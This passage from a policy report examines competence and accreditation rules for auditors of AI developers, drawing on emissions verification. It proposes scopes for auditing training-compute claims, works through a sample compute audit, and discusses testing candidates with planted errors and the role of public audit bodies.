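The most developed competence rules are probably those for people who audit management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. A company that wants to show it meets the standard can hire a certification body, a firm that audits companies and issues certificates.

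ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the requirements for these firms. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, according to its IEC catalogue entry (IEC, 2025). The standard separates generic from specific technical competence and has a clause on how people demonstrate their knowledge and experience (ISO/IEC, 2025). Other clauses cover the choice of the audit team, the use of outside technical experts, staff records and outsourcing.

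Much of this resembles emissions verification. An accreditation body can assess the certification firm, and the firm must ensure that its auditors are competent. One difference is that ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how long an audit should take. Emissions verifiers work out the time needed for each client, which gives a firm some room to win business by promising a quick verification.

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, links the need for specific competence criteria to this certification market being new. Firms in a new market have few experienced auditors to hire or learn from, so they have to rely more on the written criteria.

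According to ISO, auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems in areas such as ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. Training compute isn't on that list or in any of the headings of ISO/IEC 42006. This is unsurprising, because certifying a management system doesn't normally require recalculating a FLOP count.

### Why a sound procedure can produce a wrong number

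Suppose a developer's written procedure for estimating training compute has an engineer fill in a spreadsheet, a colleague review it and a manager sign it. A management system auditor would choose a few models, check that all three people did their part, and ask what the company does when someone finds a mistake. The developer passes if the records are in order.

But if the spreadsheet uses a superchip's peak speed for each GPU, every estimate will be doubled even when the staff follow the procedure. A compute auditor who recalculated one total from the original records should find the error.

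Conversely, a small developer might have no written procedure but employ an engineer who counts the operations correctly. The developer would do badly in a management system audit, even though its compute figure would be right.

The two kinds of auditor also reach different kinds of conclusion. A management system auditor certifies how a company works in general, and the company keeps the certificate as long as it passes further audits. An emissions verifier gives an opinion on the figures in one report. Someone trained only to audit management systems may never have had to decide whether a 19 per cent gap between two estimates matters.

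A compute auditor could still use a management system certificate as some evidence that the developer's own checks catch mistakes. That would lower what emissions verifiers call control risk, so the auditor might recalculate fewer figures, but would still have to recalculate some.

### Proposals for an auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for auditing the leading AI developers. It calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and to compare their practices with regulations, industry practice and the developers' own policies. Several of its authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers have an interest in who would qualify to do it.

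Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. People without accreditation could have limited roles in an audit, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole. These roles resemble those of the technical expert and lead auditor in the EU's emissions rules.

Their example endorsements don't include compute accounting, although they discuss it elsewhere in the paper. The omission fits the purpose of the audits, which would cover four kinds of risk: misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Training compute is a way to decide which models deserve attention, so it doesn't belong to any of the four. However, the auditors would have access to information about training processes and how a company allocates its compute, and someone with the right skills could use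 much the same records to check a FLOP count.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit provides. The first is current best practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

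These levels show that competence has limits. Even an excellent auditor who saw only the developer's own records could miss deleted scheduler jobs, as in the earlier example. Certifying auditors without also giving them better access would do little about this kind of fraud.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the regulator that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These would protect independence but temporarily exclude some of the people who know most about large training runs. They would address missing expertise partly by letting audit organisations subcontract work or form consortia.

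*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) covers AI assurance, a broader field than auditing that also includes impact assessments and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American one, collaborated on the study. The researchers interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing AI, evaluating models, writing technical standards, or training and certifying practitioners.

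The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. They also supported certifying people and teams, but disagreed about who should do it. Some warned that certification might not make practices consistent enough to improve them. Fifteen interviews can show a range of opinions, but not how common each one is in the industry.

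The three areas do not include data auditing, which the EU requires emissions auditors to know. People who test a model for bias may seldom need it, but a compute auditor would use it constantly. Someone with strong technical, legal and risk management skills could still fail to notice that a developer's list of training jobs was incomplete.

Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification, in which people complete separate "tracks" for different specialisms. Their example is that someone who assures AI in finance needs different skills from someone who assures AI in social media. They also want governments to support the training through national skills and education programmes.

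The UK government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Groves and colleagues mention its AI Management Essentials tool, which companies use to assess themselves, so no qualified auditor is needed. In September 2025 the government announced plans for a group of organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, which could later support professional certification.

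Sources describe auditors' independence in different ways, so an auditor's title doesn't show who chose or paid the auditor. Groves and colleagues call an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and "third-party" if it doesn't. By that definition an EU emissions verifier is a second party, because the operator hires it. IEC describes certification bodies as third parties, although they also work for the companies they audit.

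### The White House Accord

The newest commitments in the United States call for auditors without specifying their qualifications. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of control at each company: controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

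On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their own controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The report mentions no qualifications for the auditors. A company may have to choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will use. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors' work has no deadline.

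Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that unless rules define who may conduct an assessment, two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence, and thinks neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. An auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warning that careless auditors could undercut careful ones.

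Both firms sell audits and could gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but the worry about undercutting is reasonable. If a developer can satisfy the accord with either a two-week audit or a three-month one, and the public can't tell which was better, the three-month auditor will struggle to justify its fee.

The argument over evaluators has also been about trust as much as skill, and a technical exam would not settle the question of trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk.

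### State laws and federal proposals

Illinois has gone further than the accord. A law that its governor signed in July 2026 requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

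The auditor must have "demonstrated competence". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that this includes experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones. An accounting firm could apparently meet this part of the requirement by bringing in specialists. The lead auditor must sign the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but does not seem to have to be one of the experts. The EU is stricter with emissions verifiers, whose lead auditors must know the industry themselves.

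Skadden describes the Illinois law as generally tracking California's frontier AI law, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Illinois uses the same test, whether a developer needs an auditor depends partly on its compute count, but the auditor's required expertise is in safety. A developer that undercounted its training compute might avoid the audit, and no auditor would notice the error.

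New York nearly had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it from the state's AI safety law after months of negotiations strongly influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

California has chosen a voluntary system in which the state approves some auditors. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. These organisations need demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable measurements and methods, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the agency has until the start of 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*.

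BSA, a software industry association, complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications. The bill directed the agency to consider whether an applicant could assess AI risks, employed enough technical experts and could manage conflicts of interest. How strict the qualifications are therefore depends largely on the criteria the agency writes. The agency could ask applicants to find planted errors in a set of records, or it could accept a list of employees with computer science degrees.

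A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes an earlier version that would have required auditors to enrol, pay a fee and supply details about themselves and their methods. Such a registry helps clients find out who an auditor is, but it is much weaker evidence of ability than the exam California gives its emissions verifiers.

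Congress is considering a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, license and oversee independent verification organisations (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If the Center tested applicants properly, developers would have less freedom to choose a weak auditor.

### Evaluators in the EU and inside AI companies

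The EU AI Act sets criteria for some evaluators. Under Article 92, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. They must meet the criteria in Article 68, which are expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

"Expertise in AI" is broad enough that a researcher who studies how models can help people make weapons might meet the criteria without ever having read a job scheduler's records. The Commission could choose an expert on distributed training to check a compute figure, but the law doesn't require it to. The law also doesn't divide experts by subject, the way accreditation bodies divide emissions verifiers by industry.

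AI companies have also made their own arrangements with evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each working within an agreed scope.

Unlike an emissions verifier's scope of accreditation, this scope is only what the assessor and the developer have agreed the assessor will examine. An assessor could therefore be highly competent in a subject outside its scope, or be allowed to examine something it doesn't fully understand.

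Anthropic has also called for laws on independent evaluation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make these risks grow faster. As in Illinois, compute would help determine which models need testing, but the tests would not cover compute itself.

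Anthropic's accompanying framework would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A compute auditor needs some of these details for the architecture method. Under such a rule, the auditor could use them but not publish the calculation, so outsiders would have to rely more on the auditor's competence.

The table compares the main schemes. The two proposals from researchers are not in force.

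| Scheme | Who is qualified | Who decides | On what evidence | For what scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification firms and their auditors | An accreditation body assesses the firm; the firm assesses its staff | Knowledge and experience, including technical competence in AI | AI management systems |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Auditors of leading developers | A new accreditation programme | Tiered certifications and specialty endorsements | Safety and security claims and practices |
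| Proposal by Groves and colleagues | AI assurance professionals | Not settled | Completion of modular tracks | AI systems in general or a specialism |
| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator | The developer | None specified | Whether the developer's controls work |
| Illinois law | An independent auditor | Apparently the developer | Demonstrated competence, including access to safety experts | Compliance with the act and related controls |
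| California's SB 813 | Independent verification organisations | A state agency | Demonstrated expertise, under criteria the agency has to develop | Risks of AI systems and models |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Independent experts | The European Commission | Expertise in AI, independence and ability to do the work | Evaluation of general-purpose models |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements | Selected evaluation organisations | The developer | The developer's own judgment | Whatever the two sides agree |

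The criteria are this general partly because skill in safety auditing is hard to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how difficult it still is to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. If examiners disagree about how to establish that a model is safe, they will struggle to write an exam that tests whether auditors can do so.

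Compute auditors are easier to test. An examiner can take the records of a training run with a known compute total, change the number of active parameters or hide a few jobs, and see whether the candidate notices. Testing them therefore doesn't have to wait for agreement on how to test safety auditors. Lack of demand may be the greater obstacle, since none of these laws and commitments appears to require a developer to hire anyone to check its FLOP count.

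## How could compute auditors be accredited by scope and organised in teams?

The accreditation scheme below is an illustration that applies ideas from the EU's emissions rules to training compute. No existing law or standard contains it. It assumes that a developer hires an accredited firm to check the developer's statement of training compute, and that the firm's certificate lists what the firm may check.

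### Dividing the work into scopes

A boundary between two scopes makes sense if the work on each side needs different skills, and if enough firms can qualify on each side to give developers a choice. The second condition is hard to meet in a small market. If 12 developers each needed one audit a year, four firms could have three clients each. If the work were divided into 12 scopes, some scopes might have only one client or none.

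It would be simpler to have one scope for all training methods than separate scopes for training on existing text, reinforcement learning and distillation. Many large models go through several of these stages. If a firm needed accreditation for every stage, as emissions verifiers appear to for sites that combine activities, one accredited only for training on existing text could audit very few leading models. The single scope's competence criteria would include every method, because the skills differ. For example, someone who can count the tokens in a text dataset may not know how to find the attempts that a model generated and the developer threw away.

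Scopes could instead be divided by hardware and location, with one each for developers' own clusters, rented clouds and multiple sites. An auditor can count the chips and inspect the meters in a developer's own building, but has to rely more on contracts and the cloud company's confirmation when the chips are rented. With several sites, the auditor must make sure that nobody has left one out or counted the same work twice. But much of the other knowledge auditors need is the same for all three scopes, including peak speeds, utilisation and the rules on what counts. These scopes would also be inconvenient for a developer that started training on rented chips and finished on chips it owned.

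The type of claim is a better basis for accreditation scopes. A developer might state how much compute one run used, how much went into a model cumulatively, or that it carried out no undeclared runs. An auditor checks one run by recalculating its total from a single set of records. Checking a cumulative total also requires tracing earlier models and synthetic data, then applying the European Commission's counting rules to them.

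Checking for undeclared runs is different work from recalculating declared ones, and an auditor who is good at recalculation may never have had to look for a missing run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which combines records of chips' activity to show that they did not, for example, train a model above a FLOP threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why a developer would have to produce all its records. If the verifier knows how many chips there are and the developer says they ran almost continuously, any record the developer withholds leaves computing time unexplained.

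| Basis for scopes | Does it track a difference in skill? | Would enough firms qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, but many models need several of the skills | Probably not, since most firms would need almost every scope |
| Hardware and site | Partly; the evidence differs more than the technical knowledge | Probably |
| Type of claim | Yes | Probably for one run or a cumulative total; few at first for undeclared runs |

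Using all three bases together would create 27 scopes, and a firm covering all of them would need 108 sets of competence criteria, one for each of the four roles in each scope. A more manageable scheme might have four scopes, based mainly on the type of claim.

| Scope | What the firm may check | Closest emissions group |
|---|---|---|
| A | The compute used in one training run | 1a, simple combustion |
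| B | The cumulative compute used for a model | 1b, any combustion |
| C, in addition to B | That a stated set of chips carried out no undeclared run above a stated size during a stated period | 98, data for free allowances |
| D | A new kind of work, described in detail on the certificate | 99, activities added by a member state |

New firms could start with scope A. It would suit companies that modify someone else's model, because they may have only one run of their own to compare with a third of the original model's compute. Checking a model against the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require scope B.

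Scope C would work like group 98, which a verifier must hold in addition to the group for the industry. The consolidated emissions regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) requires an accreditation body's team assessing a firm for group 98 to include someone who knows about free-allowance data. Similarly, a team assessing a firm for scope C should include someone who has accounted for all the computing time on a large cluster.

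Scope D would let firms audit a new kind of training before anyone revised the list of scopes. For example, a developer might train a model across thousands of volunteers' home computers, with no central job scheduler and no useful electricity meter. A public authority should decide when to open the category, as member states do for group 99, because otherwise a firm could write a flattering description of work it wanted to sell.

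The accreditation body could put conditions on a certificate to account for differences in hardware. For example, a firm with no experience of electricity meters might receive scope B for rented clusters only.

### A sample audit

Suppose a developer reports that it used 9.12 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, just below the EU's threshold. It trained the model on 8,192 rented H100 GPUs for 32 days. It also owns 512 H100s, on which an earlier model generated some of the training data. Both models have 60 billion active parameters. The developer calculated:

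Training on 25 trillion tokens: 6 × 60 billion × 25 trillion = 9.0 × 10^24

Generating 1 trillion of those tokens: 2 × 60 billion × 1 trillion = 0.12 × 10^24

The audit firm, which holds scope B, sends a lead auditor, a training specialist and a hardware and metering expert. It appoints an independent reviewer from outside the team.

The lead auditor first works out how large an error would have to be to matter. An omission of 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 10 per cent of the reported figure, would hide that the model had reached the threshold. The auditor therefore decides to check the 512 owned chips closely, even though they are only about 6 per cent of the total, and asks the developer to authorise the cloud company to send its rental records directly to the audit firm.

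The lead auditor also has to decide whether anyone needs to visit the rented cluster. A compute audit firm could adapt the emissions rules for airlines, which allow a virtual visit if the verifier can see all the relevant data remotely and its risk analysis supports this. The verifier must still go in person if it is verifying the airline for the first time, if it has made no physical visit in the previous two reporting periods, or if the monitoring plan has changed significantly. In this example, the team visits both sites because the developer is a new client.

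The training specialist confirms the number of active parameters from the configuration files and the number of tokens from the checkpoints. The rental records show about 6.3 million chip hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that also gives about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the main figure looks sound.

The hardware expert examines the owned chips. At 20 per cent utilisation, the chips would need about 14 days to generate a trillion tokens. If each chip and its share of the server drew 0.9 kW, they would use about 0.15 GWh in that time. The rack meters recorded 1.5 GWh, which is consistent with about 137 days of work.

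The expert reports the gap to the lead auditor, who asks the training specialist to find out what the chips were doing. The generation logs show that the earlier model produced 10 trillion tokens and the developer discarded nine trillion of them. Under the Commission's guidelines, generating the discarded tokens counts too:

2 × 60 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^24

The correct total is therefore 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

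The developer might reply that its original figure was within the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows. The emissions system treats an omission as a misstatement, but not permitted measurement uncertainty. The developer left out the discarded tokens rather than estimating their number imprecisely, so by the same reasoning the lead auditor concludes that the statement is materially wrong.

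The independent reviewer checks whether the file supports that conclusion. The reviewer might ask whether the rental records came directly from the cloud company, and whether anyone checked that the new model did not start from the earlier model's parameters. If it did start from them, the compute used to train the earlier model would count as well. A reviewer who could not judge the meter evidence would need help from another expert.

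In this team, the training specialist is a full auditor and the hardware specialist is a technical expert, because checking meters and chip inventories is easier to assign as a separate task than examining questions about training.

Even so, the hardware expert has to understand the purpose of the audit, because an expert asked only whether the meters worked could have truthfully said yes and looked no further. Everyone on the team, and the reviewer, should know which activities count, how far the reported figure is from the threshold, and roughly how much time and electricity a given amount of training requires. They also need to know how to handle confidential records and whom to tell when two figures are inconsistent.

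### Testing candidates with planted errors

For a first test, candidates could spend two days examining training-run records in which examiners have planted errors, then submit a list of findings and a draft opinion.

The accreditation body could create the records by training a small model itself. Running 64 H100s for a week at 40 per cent utilisation would produce about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and use 10,752 chip hours, a tiny fraction of what Llama 3.1 405B needed. A run this small would lack some of the complications of a large one, so the examiners might have to add some, such as a second site. They would also need several versions of the test, since candidates will tell their colleagues what was in it.

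| What the examiners plant | Effect on the developer's total | What a good candidate does |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation uses all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | Several times too high | Notices that the chips could not have done so much work |
| A job labelled "test" produced the run's starting parameters | 8 per cent too low | Traces the first checkpoint to its source |
| The log repeats 400 steps after a crash | 0.1 per cent too high | Corrects it and moves on |
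| The training log has changed since the developer signed its checksum | Unknown | Asks for the original and checks more records |
| A GPU's serial number changes during the run | None | Finds the repair record and makes no accusation |
| The examiners have deleted one job from every record | 15 per cent too low | Cannot find it, but states that the opinion depends on complete records |

Auditors may see signed logs as evidence more often. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign records of a training run, including the accelerator type, code version, start and end times, and a checksum (a short code calculated from a file that changes if someone edits the file) of the training logs. The signed records are tied to the exact model the run produced, so a developer can't reuse them for another model.

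A candidate should know the limits of this evidence. A developer's signature on a false log would still be valid. The proposed records also give the type of accelerator but not the number, so an auditor could not calculate chip hours from them alone.

Examiners should mark candidates on how serious their errors are. A candidate who found every minor mistake but missed the job that took the model over the threshold should fail. A candidate who found that job but accused the developer of hiding a GPU that a technician had replaced should also fail.

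Each role would need its own version of the test. A prospective lead auditor could direct a team through the exercise, a hardware expert could inspect real racks with a few chips missing, and a reviewer could receive a finished file with a plausible but wrong draft opinion. Using the same tests in every firm would also make it less likely that one firm would pass people whom another would reject.

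Passing would qualify a candidate only for supervised work. Compute audit firms could require supervised work from everyone at first, including people who meet the criteria, because candidates who do well with a prepared file may still struggle to get records from an uncooperative engineer. Candidates could gain some of this experience by auditing smaller models whose developers volunteered.

### Objections to borrowing from emissions verification

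With so few developers, accreditation bodies would have few real audits to witness, but they could watch most of them. If there were 12 audits a year, assessors could attend every one, whereas an emissions accreditation body sees only a small sample. They could also watch practice audits. The emissions rules already let one country's accreditation body ask another's to carry out surveillance on its behalf, so assessors from several countries could share what they learned. These measures would not help a small firm cope with losing a client.

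A firm's knowledge could also become outdated before its certificate expired. An emissions certificate can last up to five years. A firm accredited in early 2021 might have known how to count operations for training on text, but not how to handle the large reinforcement learning runs that developers carried out a few years later. An accreditation body could issue certificates for two years instead. It would also assess the firm annually, and could carry out an extraordinary assessment if training methods changed suddenly.

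The emissions rules require a firm to report significant changes in its own status or operation, but a new method used by its clients might not qualify. A compute scheme could require the firm to tell the accreditation body whenever a client used a method missing from the firm's competence criteria. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the key assumptions behind them no longer hold.

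Many of the people who understand large training runs work for the companies that need auditing. The emissions rules, if applied to compute audits, would exclude some of them. A verifier cannot use staff with an actual or potential conflict of interest. It also cannot verify an operator's report if it helped design the operator's monitoring method or maintain the operator's reporting system. A compute audit firm would similarly have to refuse a client whose compute-tracking software it had built. Common ownership and shared finances also create a conflict, so a cloud company that owned part of a developer should not audit that developer.

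Audit firms could recruit from universities, public supercomputing centres and companies that run clusters for purposes other than AI training. These recruits would need to learn the latest training methods, but they would already understand schedulers, chips and failures. Hiring someone from a rival developer would be more difficult because, although they might not be biased towards the client, the client would have good reason not to show them its model's architecture.

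Accreditation bodies would have a similar problem finding assessors, but they could add technical experts to their teams. The European Commission's rules for imported goods require such experts to understand accreditation, verification and the calculation of emissions, as well as their own subject. Under similar rules, a cluster engineer would need some training before joining a team that assessed compute auditors. Alternatively, one country's accreditation body could specialise in compute and serve other countries, as small countries can already arrange for emissions.

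The test with planted errors would also help, because an assessor with the answers could mark most of it without being able to find every error unaided. But somebody still has to write good questions, and if the question writers did not know about a common mistake, the test would omit it and the assessors would not notice.

Confidentiality is harder to protect when several people check the records. In the example above, four people would see the developer's records, and the reviewer's expert and two assessors could bring the total to seven. A developer might want to show its architecture to only one of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information to only part of the audit team, on the developer's site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The reviewer and the assessors could also read the most sensitive records on site.

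They also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share. This may suit background material, but a reviewer can't trace a number through a summary that leaves out the source. A reasonable minimum would be for two people, including the reviewer, to see the original record behind every important figure. If only one auditor had seen the number of active parameters, for example, nobody else could catch a misreading.

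The most serious objection is that emissions verification is designed mainly to find errors in reports, whereas a developer may hide a run completely. Emissions verifiers look for missing fuel and can encounter fraud, but a refinery is much harder to hide than a set of jobs on a remote cluster. Scope C would partly address this by requiring the auditor to account for how the chips' time was used.

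A simple calculation shows how demanding this would be. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s, which provide 175 million chip hours in a year, and the auditor explains 95 per cent of those hours. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16 bits, the remaining 5 per cent could provide:

8.76 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is enough to train an undeclared model above the EU's threshold. Under these assumptions, the auditor would have to explain at least 96 per cent of the hours to rule one out, and a larger share if the developer could have used a faster number format. Unexplained hours from earlier years could also matter if a hidden run continued from one year to the next.

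The auditor must also check that the explanations are true, because a developer could label a hidden training run as customer use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A trusted data centre could rerun part of a declared job to confirm that the job took place. Or the owner could split chips into small groups, with connections between the groups too slow for them to train a large model together. The auditor could then exclude those chips without examining every job.

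Both methods fail if the auditor doesn't know about some of the chips. A private auditor can ask a developer for a complete list of its data centres but has no power to search for others, though a public body might. The opinion under scope C should therefore name the chips it covers and should not state that the developer has no undeclared runs anywhere.

### What public bodies could do

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes to find out when public bodies conduct audits themselves. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

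They rated each industry as high, medium or low on factors such as the potential harm to outsiders, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking. They used rough proxies, such as salaries for how specialised auditors' skills were and the number of Google News results for public concern. They then looked at who developed the audits, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

Public bodies were most involved where the risks were serious or uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking was costly and a few companies dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation were the clearest examples. Private auditors did most of the checking for company accounts and radio devices, where there is much more to audit and the potential harm is lower.

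For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require deep access to a model. They would leave most audits of companies' governance and security to private firms, under public oversight that includes schemes to accredit auditors' expertise. They mention audits of computing resources as an emerging type, but do not analyse who should carry them out.

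Their reasoning suggests dividing the work between private firms and a public body. Private firms could check declared totals, which should become fairly routine once the counting rules are clear. Looking for undeclared runs is more expensive, and a mistake could leave a powerful model without any oversight. It may also require information that cloud companies and chip vendors would not provide voluntarily, so a public body with legal powers to obtain it would be better placed to do this part.

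Public bodies could also choose the auditor. Stein and colleagues suggest assigning each audit to a firm with the right expertise from a pool. This would remove a firm's incentive to be lenient in order to keep a client.

The comparison is limited evidence for any of these arrangements. Stein and colleagues studied who performs audits. They did not study whether public auditors find more problems, or try to establish cause and effect. A dangerous industry may have public auditors because that works best, or because politicians wanted to appear responsive after a scandal.

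They also estimated how many staff public bodies would need for AI audits. They counted the public employees involved in similar work in seven of the American regimes, then scaled the numbers to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. The table gives five of the results.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
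| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

From these figures, they conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of audit staff if AI remains a high-risk and concentrated industry. They call the estimates initial and rough. Scaling by revenue is particularly weak, because an industry's revenue can double without requiring more audits. The figure for company accounts is also misleadingly low, because it includes two posts at the US Securities and Exchange Commission but leaves out the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the body that inspects the auditors.

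Stein and colleagues also asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work different audits would take. The estimates range from one person working for a few weeks on a company's quality management documents to up to 100 people spending a month on expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model.

Checking declared compute would probably be closer to the lower end. If four people spent six weeks on each of 12 models a year, the work would take 288 person-weeks, or between six and seven full-time staff. A public body could employ that many people, which might cost less than accrediting and supervising several private firms. But its auditors could make the same mistakes as private ones, so they should also have to pass the test with planted errors.
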